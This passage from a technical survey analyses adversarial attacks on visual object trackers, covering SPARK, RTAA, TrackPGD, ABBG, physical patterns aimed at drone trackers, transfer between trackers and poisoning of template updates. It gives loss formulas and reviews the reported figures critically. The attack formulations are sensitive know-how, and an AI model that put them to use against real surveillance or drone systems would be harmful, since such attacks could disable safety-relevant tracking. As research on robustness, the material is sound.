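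ROMTrack did better on UAV123. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues varied the IoU attack's noise limit, which its developers had set to 10,000 for the total amount of noise in the frame:

| Noise limit | ROMTrack's success score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.74 | – |
| 8,000 | 66.85 | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 65.46 | 6.1% |
| 12,000 | 63.61 | 8.8% |

They describe this as good robustness, but to save time they had also weakened the attack by allowing it only ten steps towards heavy noise in each frame. The original attack has no such limit. The attack also depends heavily on its random starting point. Some videos were unfinished after 48 hours, but after a restart the attack moved on to the next video in less than two hours.

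### Why a larger perturbation limit seemed not to matter

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues also used SPARK and RTAA to attack TransT on UAV123, with perturbation limits of 2.55, 5.1, 10.2, 20.4 and 40.8 levels. SPARK's results were nearly the same at every limit. RTAA's results were the same at the three highest limits, but the attack was weaker at the two lowest. The researchers suggested that reusing earlier perturbations makes the attacks insensitive to the limit.

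The step sizes offer a simpler explanation. Both attacks took ten steps per frame, each of one level for RTAA and 0.3 levels for SPARK, so the new steps in one frame can add at most 10 levels for RTAA and 3 for SPARK. Raising RTAA's limit from 10.2 to 40.8 does not affect those steps, which is consistent with where its results stopped changing.

For SPARK, the stated limit did not cap the total change either. The printed algorithm limits each new perturbation and then adds the sum of up to 30 earlier ones. The measured image quality supports this reading. In one video, "bubble", the structural similarity (SSIM) of seven search regions fell below 50% even with the limit at 2.55, and averaged 37%. SSIM compares brightness and structure in small windows. If the total change $\delta$ never exceeds 2.55 levels, the loss in the structure part is at most

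$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\delta)}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C}\le\frac{2.55^2}{58.5}\approx 0.11$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the variances of the clean and altered windows and $C=(0.03\times 255)^2$ is the usual constant. The brightness part can fall much further only in almost black areas. An SSIM of 37% therefore means that the real perturbation was almost certainly much larger than 2.55 levels.

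The limit does matter when it applies to the whole perturbation. Gebremedhin and colleagues applied it this way in their attack on SAM2, which used one pattern per video. Tracking quality fell to 0.562 with a limit of 4 levels, 0.420 with 8 and 0.390 with 16.

### Evidence from stronger attacks

Better tests of whether transformers resist attack apply the same strong attack to both kinds of tracker. The 2025 low-frequency query attack did about as much damage to two transformer trackers as to SiamRPN++, and FlyTrap's umbrella pattern succeeded more often against MixFormer than against a SiamRPN tracker. Neither result suggests that attention protects a tracker.

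Two gradient attacks from 2024 target transformer trackers that have no candidate list, which earlier attacks did not cover. One starts from the predicted mask and the other from the predicted box.

### TrackPGD: a loss from the predicted mask

Nokabadi, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *TrackPGD*, adapted SegPGD, an attack on networks that assign every pixel to a class. If $M$ is the predicted mask and $G$ the mask that counts as correct, SegPGD's loss for an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels is

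$$L_{\text{seg}}(M,G)=\frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\,L_{\text{pos}}+\frac{\lambda}{HW}\,L_{\text{neg}}$$

Here $L_{\text{pos}}$ is the cross-entropy over pixels that the network still classifies correctly, $L_{\text{neg}}$ is the cross-entropy over pixels it already misclassifies, and the weight $\lambda$ changes during the attack. Separating the two terms lets the attacker concentrate on pixels that are not yet misclassified.

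A tracker's mask has only two classes, so making a pixel wrong is the same as giving it the opposite label. TrackPGD uses both descriptions at once:

$$L_\Delta=L_{\text{seg}}(M,G)-L_{\text{seg}}(M,1-G)$$

The attacker uses the previous frame's mask as $G$, so no hand-drawn outline is needed. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the contribution of a pixel on the object is proportional to $-\ln p+\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pixel's predicted probability of belonging to the object. RTAA increases the same quantity for candidate boxes.

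The full loss combines $L_\Delta$ with a measure of overlap:

$$L=\lambda_1\,\alpha_t(1-p_t)^\gamma L_\Delta+\lambda_2\left(1-2\,\mathrm{IoU}(M,G)\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the correct label and $\alpha_t$ and $\gamma$ are settings. The factor $(1-p_t)^\gamma$ comes from focal loss, which helps networks learn when one class is much rarer than the other, as object pixels usually are. In an attack, however, this factor gives most weight to pixels that are already wrong, and so works against SegPGD's emphasis on the correct ones.

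Nokabadi, Pequignot and colleagues also chose the direction of the gradient step separately for each tracker, using whichever worked better, which makes it harder to attribute the results to the loss as written. But the difference loss did work best in a test on MixFormerM. On the DAVIS2016 videos, average mask overlap fell from 85.8% to 52.9% with $L_{\text{seg}}(M,G)$ alone, 37.3% with the term for the opposite labels alone, and 30.3% with $L_\Delta$.

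The table shows the mask results on VOT2022.

| Tracker and attack | EAO | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormerM, none | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| MixFormerM, IoU attack | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| MixFormerM, TrackPGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| OSTrackSTS, none | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| OSTrackSTS, IoU attack | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| OSTrackSTS, TrackPGD | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.86 |

OSTrackSTS is OSTrack with AlphaRefine attached, and MixFormerM also uses AlphaRefine. On both trackers, TrackPGD changed only the crop that goes to AlphaRefine and left the tracking network's input clean. The attack therefore disrupted the mask network and did not test the attention layers that find the object. This is consistent with OSTrackSTS's almost unchanged robustness, since the tracker could keep following the object while its masks deteriorated, but it does not explain MixFormerM's drop from 0.88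 to 0.08. The cause may be how each tracker uses AlphaRefine or the attack's settings for each tracker.

TransT-SEG allows a cleaner test because one network produces both its boxes and its masks. On VOT2016, its average number of failures rose from 37 to 483 under TrackPGD. The average was 833 under RTAA, 283 under SPARK, 115 under the IoU attack and 43 under cooling-shrinking. Attacking the mask can therefore badly degrade the boxes too, though RTAA, whose loss targets the boxes directly, did more damage. Nokabadi and colleagues did not run TrackPGD on a Siamese tracker, although SiamMask, which also predicts masks, would have been an obvious candidate.

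### ABBG: a loss from one predicted box

MixFormer and ROMTrack without added mask networks give TrackPGD nothing to attack, but they do return a box. Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné (2024), in *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers*, built a loss from that box alone. For each frame, the attack repeats the following steps ten times:

1. Run the tracker and record its box, with position $(x,y)$ and size $(w,h)$.
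2. Create 1,024 false boxes by adding random offsets between 0.1 and 0.4 to the position and multiplying the size by random factors between 0.7 and 0.9.
3. Keep the false boxes that overlap the predicted one most, apparently the best 80%.
4. Compute the loss below, take a gradient step and clip the perturbation to 10 levels.

$$L_{\text{ABBG}}=\sum_i \ell_r(b,\,b_i^*)$$

Here $b$ is the predicted box, $b_i^*$ is a false box and $\ell_r$ is the smooth L1 loss, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones. All the false boxes are smaller than the predicted box and lie to its lower right, so their contributions to the gradient don't cancel.

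The large number of false boxes may be unnecessary. If the coordinates are fractions of the search region, as the size of the offsets suggests, the differences fall within the quadratic part of the usual smooth L1 loss. The gradient with respect to the predicted box is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b-b_i^*)=n\,(b-\bar b^*)$$

where $\bar b^*$ is the average false box. A single false box at that average would give the same gradient apart from the factor $n$, and a sign-based step ignores that factor. What matters for the attack is probably that it sends a gradient back from the box at all.

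The results on GOT-10k change the picture of which trackers are robust. The table gives average overlap.

| Attack | TransT-M | ROMTrack | MixFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.729 | 0.696 |
| IoU attack | 0.587 | 0.597 | 0.625 |
| TrackPGD | 0.388 | not applicable | not applicable |
| RTAA | 0.173 | not applicable | not applicable |
| SPARK | 0.116 | not applicable | not applicable |
| ABBG | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

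MixFormer scored highest under the IoU attack but lowest under ABBG. The earlier ranking therefore reflected the attacks available and did not predict how these trackers would behave when an attacker used their gradients. ROMTrack's more elaborate handling of the template did not noticeably help it.

Nokabadi and colleagues did not test ABBG on any Siamese tracker. The nearest comparison is RTAA, which reduced the scores of SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN to 0.032 and 0.037 on the same benchmark. The trackers cannot be ranked using results from two different attacks, and the scores are too low for a ranking to mean much. But white-box attackers can make both kinds of tracker fail almost completely.

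ABBG's lead over older attacks on TransT-M is smaller on other benchmarks. On VOT2022, ABBG lowered EAO from 0.542 to 0.007, and SPARK lowered it to 0.009. On UAV123, success fell to 0.024 under ABBG and 0.056 under SPARK, but precision fell further under SPARK, to 0.068 compared with 0.079 under ABBG. The paper gives the wrong percentage drops in UAV123 success for two other attacks. RTAA lowered success from 0.697 to 0.083, which is a drop of 88%, not the printed 58%. TrackPGD lowered it to 0.264, which is a drop of 62%, not the printed 26%.

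SPARK also altered the VOT2022 images least, with an SSIM of 94%, compared with 90% for ABBG, 64% for TrackPGD and 60% for RTAA. SPARK therefore remains competitive on trackers that expose their candidates. ABBG's main advantage is that it also works on trackers that don't expose them.

### Whether a second sensor helps

Some transformer trackers combine colour video with a thermal camera or an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. A second sensor could keep a tracker on its object while an attacker corrupts the first, but attacks from 2025 suggest that this protection is limited. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack for RGB-Event based Visual Object Tracking*, attacked CEUTrack, which feeds both kinds of data to one transformer. When the events arrived as a sparse 3D grid, perturbing only the colour video cut precision on the COESOT dataset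 from 75.8 to 5.0, while perturbing only the events left it at 75.0. The events were a poor backup, since CEUTrack scored just 12.6 with them alone. When the events arrived as images, attacking the colour video cut precision from 74.5 to 5.3, and attacking the events cut it to 21.6. For thermal cameras, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Stealth*, placed a patch on the object in both videos, which lowered the precision of the tracker ViPT on RGBT234 from 0.835 to 0.578. Cooling-shrinking, an attack designed for colour video alone, lowered it to 0.717. The comparison sets a visible patch against faint noise, so the gap does not prove that the thermal camera helped. A physical version of the patch, made from a colour print and a piece of aluminium foil for the thermal camera, cut ViPT's precision from 0.998 to 0.709. *ACAttack* (2025) adapts to the tracker by repeatedly weakening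 whichever sensor contributes more, and *Semantic Feature Purification for Adversarially-Aware RGB-T Tracking* warns that attackers can exploit inconsistencies between the two sensors.

### Tests on trackers of 2026

Newer transformer trackers have added parts that bring weaknesses of their own. The fast drone trackers that Liang and colleagues attacked in 2026 decide for each frame which transformer blocks to run. A small gate computes a number, and the tracker runs the block only if that number exceeds a threshold. Liang and colleagues trained their perturbation generator to reverse these decisions:

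$$L_{\text{path}}=\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(l^{\text{clean}}_{t,k}\right)l^{\text{adv}}_{t,k}$$

Here $l_{t,k}$ is the output of gate $k$ in frame $t$, and the threshold is zero. Lowering the loss pushes each gate towards the opposite of its decision on the clean frame. Other terms in the full loss flatten the tracker's score map, change its features and keep the perturbation faint.

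Some researchers argue that gates make a tracker inherently unstable, because at the threshold an arbitrarily small change in the input can switch a block on or off and change the output by a fixed amount. This is mathematically correct, but it applies only to inputs at the threshold and doesn't show how often real frames come close to it. In AVTrack, the attack reversed fewer than 12.7% of gate decisions in blocks 2 to 5 but 89.3% from block 6 onwards. This suggests that the perturbation has to build up through several layers before it can flip a gate.

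The table shows success scores on two sets of drone videos, with changes of at most about 6 levels per pixel value.

| Tracker | DTB70, clean | DTB70, attacked | UAV123, clean | UAV123, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVTrack | 65.0 | 8.2 | 66.8 | 7.5 |
| SGLATrack | 65.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 | 14.3 |
| LGTrack | 65.1 | 37.6 | 65.7 | 38.9 |

LGTrack kept more than half of its score. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to a stronger baseline, but its clean scores are no better than those of the other two trackers. Their other explanation is more convincing. LGTrack makes only three of its blocks optional, 30% of the number in AVTrack, so the attack has fewer decisions to reverse.

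AVTrack has weaknesses besides its gates. Without the path term, the attack still lowered its DTB70 score to 35.9, and RTAA, which doesn't target the gates, lowered it to 12.4 under a slightly looser limit. Reversing the gates by hand on clean video would show how much damage the wrong path does by itself. Running RTAA on LGTrack would show whether that tracker resists attacks in general or only this one.

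Gebremedhin and colleagues tested the other current branch, trackers built on the segmentation model SAM2. Adding one pattern to the whole video lowered tracking quality to between 0.387 and 0.420 across four sizes of SAM2.1, so using a larger model did not help much. They also attacked five versions that other researchers had modified to track better over long videos. DAM4SAM, which stores distractors in memory to tell them from the target, and SAM2Long, which follows several possible tracks at once, resisted the whole-video pattern slightly better than the rest. SAMURAI, which relies more on motion, was affected most. When the attack altered only the first frame, DAM4SAM held up best, but its performance still fell sharply.

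These experiments did not include any Siamese trackers or the top leaderboard trackers MCITrack, LoRAT and SUTrack. Those last three output bounding boxes, so researchers could in principle test them with an attack like ABBG, using each tracker's own gradients.

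## Transfer of attacks between trackers

The cooling-shrinking attack, whose generators were trained only against SiamRPN++, barely affected TransT and MixFormer. Transfer from a source tracker $A$ to a victim tracker $B$ matters most to attackers who can download a public tracker but do not have the parameters of the one inside a drone or camera.

One way to measure transfer is to compare its damage with that of a white-box attack by the same method on the same victim:

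$$T_{A\to B}=\frac{S_B-S_B^{(A)}}{S_B-S_B^{(B)}}$$

Here $S_B$ is the victim's clean score, and the bracketed letter indicates the tracker that supplied the gradients. A value of 1 means that an attack computed on another tracker lowers the victim's score as much as one computed on the victim itself. Papers rarely report this ratio, and often describe any drop in score as good transferability.

"Transfer" also covers changes of very different difficulty. Perturbation generators usually work well on new videos. The one Yan and colleagues trained on GOT-10k cut SiamRPN++'s success score by 50% on OTB100 and 64% on LaSOT. Transfer to a tracker with a different feature network, or to a different tracker altogether, is harder.

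An attack can work on many trackers without transferring between them. ABBG, by Nokabadi and colleagues, is widely applicable because it computes new gradients through each tracker it attacks, and the attack in *Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking* queries each tracker separately.

### Changing the feature network

Guo and colleagues computed SPARK perturbations on three versions of SiamRPN++ and applied them to the other versions. The table gives the drop in precision on OTB100, in percentage points. The perturbations in the last row come from single-step FGSM, the weakest attack in their main comparison, and were computed with the attacked version's own gradients.

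| Attack computed on | Victim: AlexNet | Victim: MobileNetV2 | Victim: ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.9 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 | 54.1 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5 | 16.1 | 29.8 |
| Victim itself, FGSM | 8.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

The transferred attacks did between 4% and 30% as much damage as the white-box attacks. In five of the six cases, FGSM did at least as much damage. The exception is the transfer from ResNet-50 to MobileNetV2, where Guo and colleagues called the drop a huge degradation. They did not test random noise, so the smallest drops may have little to do with the computed pattern.

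They suggested that SPARK transfers poorly because it takes too few gradient steps, but they did not repeat the test with more. The size of the perturbation does not explain the differences between sources. The untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 changed the image by an average of 1.67 and 1.66 levels, yet the ResNet-50 perturbations did twice as much damage to the AlexNet tracker.

Even the 16.1-point drop is uncertain. *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking* (2021), by several of SPARK's developers, reports a drop of only 0.9 points for the same pair of feature networks. It also reports a 0.2-point drop for cooling-shrinking, whereas Nakka and Salzmann measured 42 points. The reason for these differences is unknown, but they are too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

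### Changing the whole tracker

Yan and colleagues applied their SiamRPN++ generator to the search regions of two other trackers on LaSOT. The success score fell by 0.058 for DaSiamRPN (from 0.458 to 0.400) and by 0.067 for DiMP (from 0.559 to 0.492), compared with 0.316 for SiamRPN++ itself. Yan and colleagues call this transferability "impressive", although the two other trackers kept about 87% of their scores. They did not test random noise on those two trackers.

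Nakka and Salzmann found much stronger transfer to several other trackers. They tested cooling-shrinking and their own universal pattern, which they had also trained on the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++. The table shows the share of its success score that each victim tracker lost.

| Victim | Cooling-shrinking, OTB100 | Universal pattern, OTB100 | Cooling-shrinking, LaSOT | Universal pattern, LaSOT |
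|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNetV2) | 57% | 68% | 74% | 75% |
| SiamBAN | 46% | 71% | 64% | 81% |
| SiamCAR | 46% | 58% | 79% | 83% |
| Ocean (online version) | 42% | 49% | 63% | 74% |
| DiMP | 1% | 2% | 21% | 28% |

Cooling-shrinking reduced the performance of the first four trackers by about the same proportion as it had reduced SiamRPN++'s in Yan and colleagues' white-box tests. It also transferred well to SiamMask, whose success score on OTB100 fell from 64.7 to 21.5, according to *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*. But neither cooling-shrinking nor that paper's own attack worked well on the older SiamFC.

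The results for DiMP show how much a claim about transfer can depend on the benchmark. The universal pattern hardly affected DiMP on OTB100 but cost it more than a quarter of its score on LaSOT, whose videos are much longer. Nakka and Salzmann attribute this to DiMP's online learning, which can absorb errors once the box has drifted. (Their text misstates DiMP's precision on LaSOT, which fell from 0.642 to 0.475 according to the paper's table.)

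The fake-target attack in *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* transferred to other trackers with mixed results. Li, Shi and colleagues trained it on SiamFC++, where it reduced the tracker's average overlap with the real object on OTB2015 by 90%. The same patterns reduced overlap by 65% for Ocean, 38% for SiamRPN++ and 27% for SiamRPN. The paper describes all three transfers as good.

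For some trackers, a transferred attack is a better choice than a query attack. On OTB100, the query-based IoU attack cut SiamBAN's success score by only 26% and slowed the tracker to 5.6 frames per second, while Nakka and Salzmann's transferred universal pattern cut the score by 71%. The IoU attack worked better against DiMP, cutting its score by 12% in Jia and colleagues' tests, compared with 2% for the transferred pattern. These comparisons are rough because the two attacks limit noise differently.

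Physical patterns have transferred poorly. Wu and colleagues found that a car surface designed to fool one of SiamFC, DaSiamRPN and SiamVGG had no noticeable effect on the other two. They then optimised a single surface on all three trackers in turn, and it fooled all three, but this result does not test transfer to an unseen tracker.

Xie and colleagues tested umbrella patterns optimised for one tracker against other trackers. The progressive patterns, which had succeeded 78.7% of the time against MixFormer in the white-box test, had an average success rate of 4.0% in these transfers. Patterns without the progressive design averaged 13.1%. The most transferable pattern, designed for MixFormer, averaged 18.2% and looked like a standing person, which Xie and colleagues suggest helped it transfer. An attacker therefore faces a trade-off between a pattern that keeps working as the drone approaches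 and one that works on more trackers.

### Steering a tracker the attacker has not seen

Targeted attacks are harder to transfer than untargeted ones because the perturbation must make the victim tracker produce a high score and a suitable box at the chosen location, not just any serious error. SPARK's targeted success rate after transfer was about 6.5%, no better than that of white-box FGSM.

Nakka and Salzmann's directional patterns did much better. In the fixed-offset test on OTB100, the box was within 20 pixels of the chosen point in the following shares of frames:

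| Victim | Share of frames |
|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNetV2) | 54.4% |
| SiamCAR | 29.5% |
| SiamBAN | 25.7% |
| Ocean (online version) | 11.3% |

The MobileNetV2 result is higher than the 45.6% that the 2020 version of the attack achieved on its source tracker, so replacing the feature network did not prevent steering. The attack steered less reliably when the rest of the tracker changed. SiamBAN lost slightly more of its success score than the MobileNetV2 tracker in the untargeted test, but it followed the chosen path less than half as often. The targeted patterns could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, twice the limit in the untargeted test.

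The patterns were more successful at moving the box in a constant direction on LaSOT, with shares of 54% to 77%. These figures are harder to interpret because a path that moves 3 pixels vertically per frame crosses a 720-pixel-high picture in at most 240 frames, while LaSOT videos average more than 2,500 frames. If the evaluation kept the target point at the edge of the picture, a box stuck there would have counted as a success. The fixed-offset shares on LaSOT were lower, from 23% to 52%. Nakka and Salzmann did not report targeted results for DiMP.

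The fake-target attack also lost more of its ability to steer the tracker toward the fake target than of its untargeted effect. On the GOT-10k validation videos, overlap with the fake target was 0.840 for the GoogLeNet version of SiamFC++, the source model, and 0.327 for the AlexNet version. This overlap started at about 0.14 on the GoogLeNet version, so about 27% of the gain over that level transferred. Overlap with the real object fell by 0.607 on the GoogLeNet version and 0.224 on the AlexNet version, so 37% of the untargeted effect transferred. Li, Shi and colleagues did not report steering results for Ocean, SiamRPN++ or SiamRPN.

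### Attacks on features

Trackers express their decisions differently, but nearly all of them first turn the image into features. An attacker can therefore ignore the boxes and scores and make the features as different as possible from their clean values:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\left(\varphi(x+\delta),\,\varphi(x)\right)$$

where $D$ measures the difference. This loss fits any tracker with a feature network $\varphi$, whatever its output looks like. However, the attacker still has to choose whose $\varphi$ to use. With the victim's own network the attack is white-box, and only with another tracker's network is it a transfer attack.

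In *Pluggable Attack for Visual Object Tracking*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed four attacks of this kind and combined them with existing attacks on trackers' decisions. They used the method on correlation-filter, Siamese and transformer trackers and reported consistent accuracy losses on OTB100, UAV123, LaSOT and the long-video dataset TLP. The abstract presents the method as a general framework that fits different trackers, which suggests that the attacker uses each victim's own features. It does not specify which tracker's gradients the attacker used, so the results do not establish transfer.

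*Saliency-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Visual Trackers* (2026) raises the same problem. Its abstract reports success on several types of tracker but does not name a source tracker for the perturbations. Computing a perturbation once on a named tracker and applying it unchanged to the others would show whether either method's perturbations transfer.

### Why some perturbations transfer

The clearest evidence of transfer comes from trackers that share parameters. Gebremedhin and colleagues transferred perturbations between SAM2.1 and four modified versions of it (DAM4SAM, SAMURAI, SAMITE and SAM2Long). First-frame perturbations reduced tracking quality to between 0.076 and 0.192, compared with 0.836 for SAM2.1 without an attack and 0.076 under the white-box attack. Whole-video patterns reduced it to between 0.447 and 0.642. All five trackers run the large SAM2.1 model and differ mainly in how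 they use memory and motion. An attacker with the public model therefore has most of the victim's parameters, so these results do not show how the attack would transfer to an unrelated tracker.

Multi-object trackers show a similar pattern. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) found that attacks on them transferred best between trackers with a common architectural lineage. Perturbations generated on MOTRv2 and CO-MOT, which build on MOTR, lowered MOTR's tracking score from 58.6 to about 43, as much as perturbations generated on MOTR itself did. Those generated on MeMOTR and Samba lowered it to between 46 and 48.

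An attack can still transfer poorly between trackers with the same type of feature network. The DiMP version that Yan and colleagues tested has a ResNet-50, like their source tracker, but lost only 12% of its score. A different feature network does not always protect a tracker either, since attacks also transferred to the MobileNetV2 version of SiamRPN++. *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations* suggests that SiamFC resisted because it has a different feature network and no region proposal network, but the test changed both at once, so their effects cannot be distinguished.

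Nakka and Salzmann's tests of separate loss terms suggest that transfer depends on the form of a tracker's output. Training the generator only to shrink boxes lowered precision by 28% for SiamRPN++ with a MobileNetV2 backbone, but by 13% for SiamCAR. Training it only to lower the target's scores reduced precision by 34% and 28%, respectively. SiamRPN++ predicts corrections to an anchor, whereas SiamCAR predicts a box directly. A perturbation that halves the box width in one tracker may therefore not do so in the other, while scores have a more similar meaning in both.

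A perturbation can weaken when the attacker and victim crop the frame differently, even if their trackers have the same parameters. SPARK's targeted success on AlexNet fell by more than a third when the attacker used the search region of a separate copy of the tracker. But mismatched crops cannot be the main reason for SPARK's weak transfer between feature networks, because the algorithm printed in the paper computes each perturbation on a crop centred on the victim's latest box. This attacker therefore needs access to the victim's predictions, which an outsider might not have.

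There is little evidence that attention itself blocks transfer. SiamRPN uses correlation and is a direct predecessor of the source tracker, yet in the GOT-10k tests by Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues, the cooling-shrinking attack lowered its score by only 6%, about as little as it lowered the scores of the attention-based trackers TransT and MixFormer.

**Post-processing.** Nakka and Salzmann varied how far from the centre the universal pattern placed its false object. The table gives tracker precision on OTB100, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

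| Victim | Four grid cells away | Eight grid cells away |
|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNetV2) | 0.272 | 0.323 |
| SiamBAN | 0.252 | 0.489 |
| SiamCAR | 0.374 | 0.480 |
| Ocean (online version) | 0.440 | 0.684 |

The longer shift weakened the attack only slightly on the tracker closely related to the source tracker, but much more on SiamBAN and Ocean. Those two trackers could have a stronger cosine window, or their features could respond less strongly to the false object. Running each victim tracker with its window switched off would separate these explanations.

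## How template updating changes the persistence of an attack

An attacker who can alter only a few frames needs the damage to last after the video is clean again, which can happen in three ways.

A corrupted first template that the tracker never replaces keeps doing damage until someone marks the object again.

An attack on later frames leaves the first template clean but can shift the search region. In the earlier example, a 91-pixel jump leaves a stationary object at the edge of the next search region. Suppose the next frame is clean and the tracker gives the object a raw score of 0.95 and the background under the box 0.05. With OpenMMLab's window setting, the final scores are 0.55 and 0.45, so the tracker returns to the object at once. A second such jump puts the object outside the search region, where the tracker cannot find it even with a perfect template.

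A tracker that updates its template during an attack may save a perturbed image of the object or, once the box has moved, an image of something else. An image of something else is likely to do more lasting harm, because the template then matches the region where the attack left the box.

### How quickly a blended template recovers

The simplest update rule blends the old template with features from the newest predicted box:

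$$T_t=(1-\eta)\,T_{t-1}+\eta\,N_t$$

Here $N_t$ stands for the new features and $\eta$ is the update rate. After $m$ poisoned updates followed by $n$ clean ones, the bad material has this share of the template's weight:

$$\left[1-(1-\eta)^m\right](1-\eta)^n$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, ten poisoned updates give the poisoned content 65% of the template's weight. Twenty clean updates then reduce that to about 8%. At 30 frames per second, this recovery takes two thirds of a second if the tracker updates on every frame, and almost seven seconds if it updates on every tenth.

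This recovery happens only if the tracker is back on the object. If the box is still on the background, the tracker keeps storing background after the attack stops. The table shows how much this affects the outcome.

| Update rate | Bad share after ten poisoned updates | Twenty updates later, tracker back on the object | Twenty updates later, tracker still on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 12% | 45% |
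| 0.1 | 65% | 8% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | almost 0 | almost 100% |

A low update rate lets little corrupted content into the template but clears it slowly, while a high rate clears it quickly, but by then the template may be too corrupted for the tracker to find the object.

SiamFC's correlation is linear in the template's features, so blending two templates blends their scores in the same proportions. Suppose the tracker in the 91-pixel example behaves this way, and 65% of its template shows the background under the box. The object's raw score falls from 0.95 to 0.37, and the background's rises from 0.05 to 0.64. The tracker now stays on the background, even without the cosine window, whereas the error would have lasted one frame if the template had not been contaminated.

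Blending can also dilute a poisoned first template, whose share of the blended template falls from 100% to 12% after twenty clean updates. But the tracker has to stay on the object long enough to collect clean crops, which a first-frame attack is meant to prevent.

*Learning the Model Update for Siamese Trackers* (2019) replaced the fixed rate with a trained network, UpdateNet:

$$\tilde{T}_i=\phi\left(T_0,\;\tilde{T}_{i-1},\;T_i\right)$$

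UpdateNet combines the first template $T_0$, the accumulated template $\tilde{T}_{i-1}$ and the template $T_i$ from the current prediction. It is trained to produce a template close to the object's true template in the next frame. It receives $T_0$ in every frame because the user marked that template, which makes it a reliable guard against drift. However, reusing $T_0$ also helps preserve an attack on the first frame. If a tracker always gave the first template half the weight, later frames could contaminate at most 50% of the combined template, but a poisoned first template would keep its 50% share for the whole video.

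### Do updates make a tracker easier to attack?

In 2020, Chen and colleagues asserted that the updating trackers CREST, MDNet and ATOM are easier to attack than Siamese trackers with a fixed template. They argued that adversarial information would pull the features in the wrong direction until the trackers almost stopped working. They gave this as a reason for leaving such trackers out of their study, so they did not test the claim. Jia and colleagues suggested the opposite that year: updating may help a tracker resist attack, because a tracker that collects samples during the video adapts better.

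Guo and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They built updating versions of three SiamRPN trackers with DSiam, a method that adapts a Siamese tracker using the tracker's own results. The table shows the drop in precision under SPARK on OTB100, in percentage points.

| Feature network | Without updating | With DSiam |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 54.1 | 56.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.8 | 37.1 |

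Guo and colleagues reported that the updating versions lost more precision than the fixed ones, and explained that updating trackers learn from results the attack has already corrupted. The AlexNet pair does not fit that claim, but it is a weak counterexample because SPARK cut the fixed tracker's precision to 6.4%, leaving little more to lose. The MobileNetV2 difference is small, and about half of it is explained by the updating version starting 1.4 points higher. Only the ResNet-50 pair shows a sizeable gap.

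Guo and colleagues computed the perturbations on the fixed-template trackers and then applied them to the updating ones, so the updating trackers faced a transfer attack. An attack computed on their own changing templates might do more damage. The mismatch may also explain why SPARK's targeted success rate was lower on the updating trackers, falling from 74.6% to 65.9% on AlexNet and from 51.4% to 44.4% on MobileNetV2.

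Yan and colleagues tested cooling-shrinking, again as a transfer attack, on DaSiamRPN with and without UpdateNet. On LaSOT, the success score fell from 0.458 to 0.400 without UpdateNet and from 0.465 to 0.399 with it. UpdateNet improved the clean score by 0.007 but gave no advantage under attack. The drop was 0.008 larger with UpdateNet. This difference is in the same direction as the ResNet-50 result, but it is too small to mean much without repeated runs.

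The main evidence that updating can protect a tracker comes from RT-MDNet, which retrains its classifier on samples from earlier frames. Jia and colleagues let it update on the frames they had attacked with RTAA to test whether updating would help.

| Measure | DaSiamRPN, no updating | RT-MDNet, updating |
|---|---|---|
| OTB100 success | 0.655 to 0.050 | 0.643 to 0.131 |
| VOT2016 EAO | 0.439 to 0.078 | 0.370 to 0.128 |
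| VOT2018 EAO | 0.380 to 0.097 | 0.176 to 0.076 |
| VOT2018 failure score | 0.272 to 1.447 | 0.567 to 1.611 |

RT-MDNet lost a smaller share of its score than DaSiamRPN on all three benchmarks, including 80% against 92% on OTB100. On VOT2018, however, it still finished with a lower EAO and a higher failure score. Jia and colleagues credited RT-MDNet's smaller loss to its lack of a regression output for RTAA to corrupt. Running RT-MDNet with its updates switched off would have separated the effect of updating from that of the missing regression output.

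The comparisons that hold the tracker fixed therefore provide slight evidence that updating is harmful, but most of the differences are small. All of these experiments perturbed every frame after the first, so they measured how well trackers perform during an attack, not how well they recover afterwards.

### Confidence gates and variation tokens

MixFormer does not blend. It keeps its first template and adds an online template, which it replaces when a prediction looks reliable. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues describe the part that makes this judgement as two attention blocks and a three-layer network that produce a confidence score $c_t$. In simplified form, the rule for the online template is

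$$T_t=\begin{cases}N_t & \text{if } c_t>\tau\\ T_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold.

This gate keeps the online template clean when an attack only lowers the tracker's confidence scores, because it blocks the update. But if an attack makes the tracker confident in a false box, the gate allows the update and the tracker replaces the whole online template. Blending at a rate of 0.1 would replace only a tenth of it. If the tracker refreshes its template every 100 frames, an attack on the single frame it selects could corrupt the template for the next 100.

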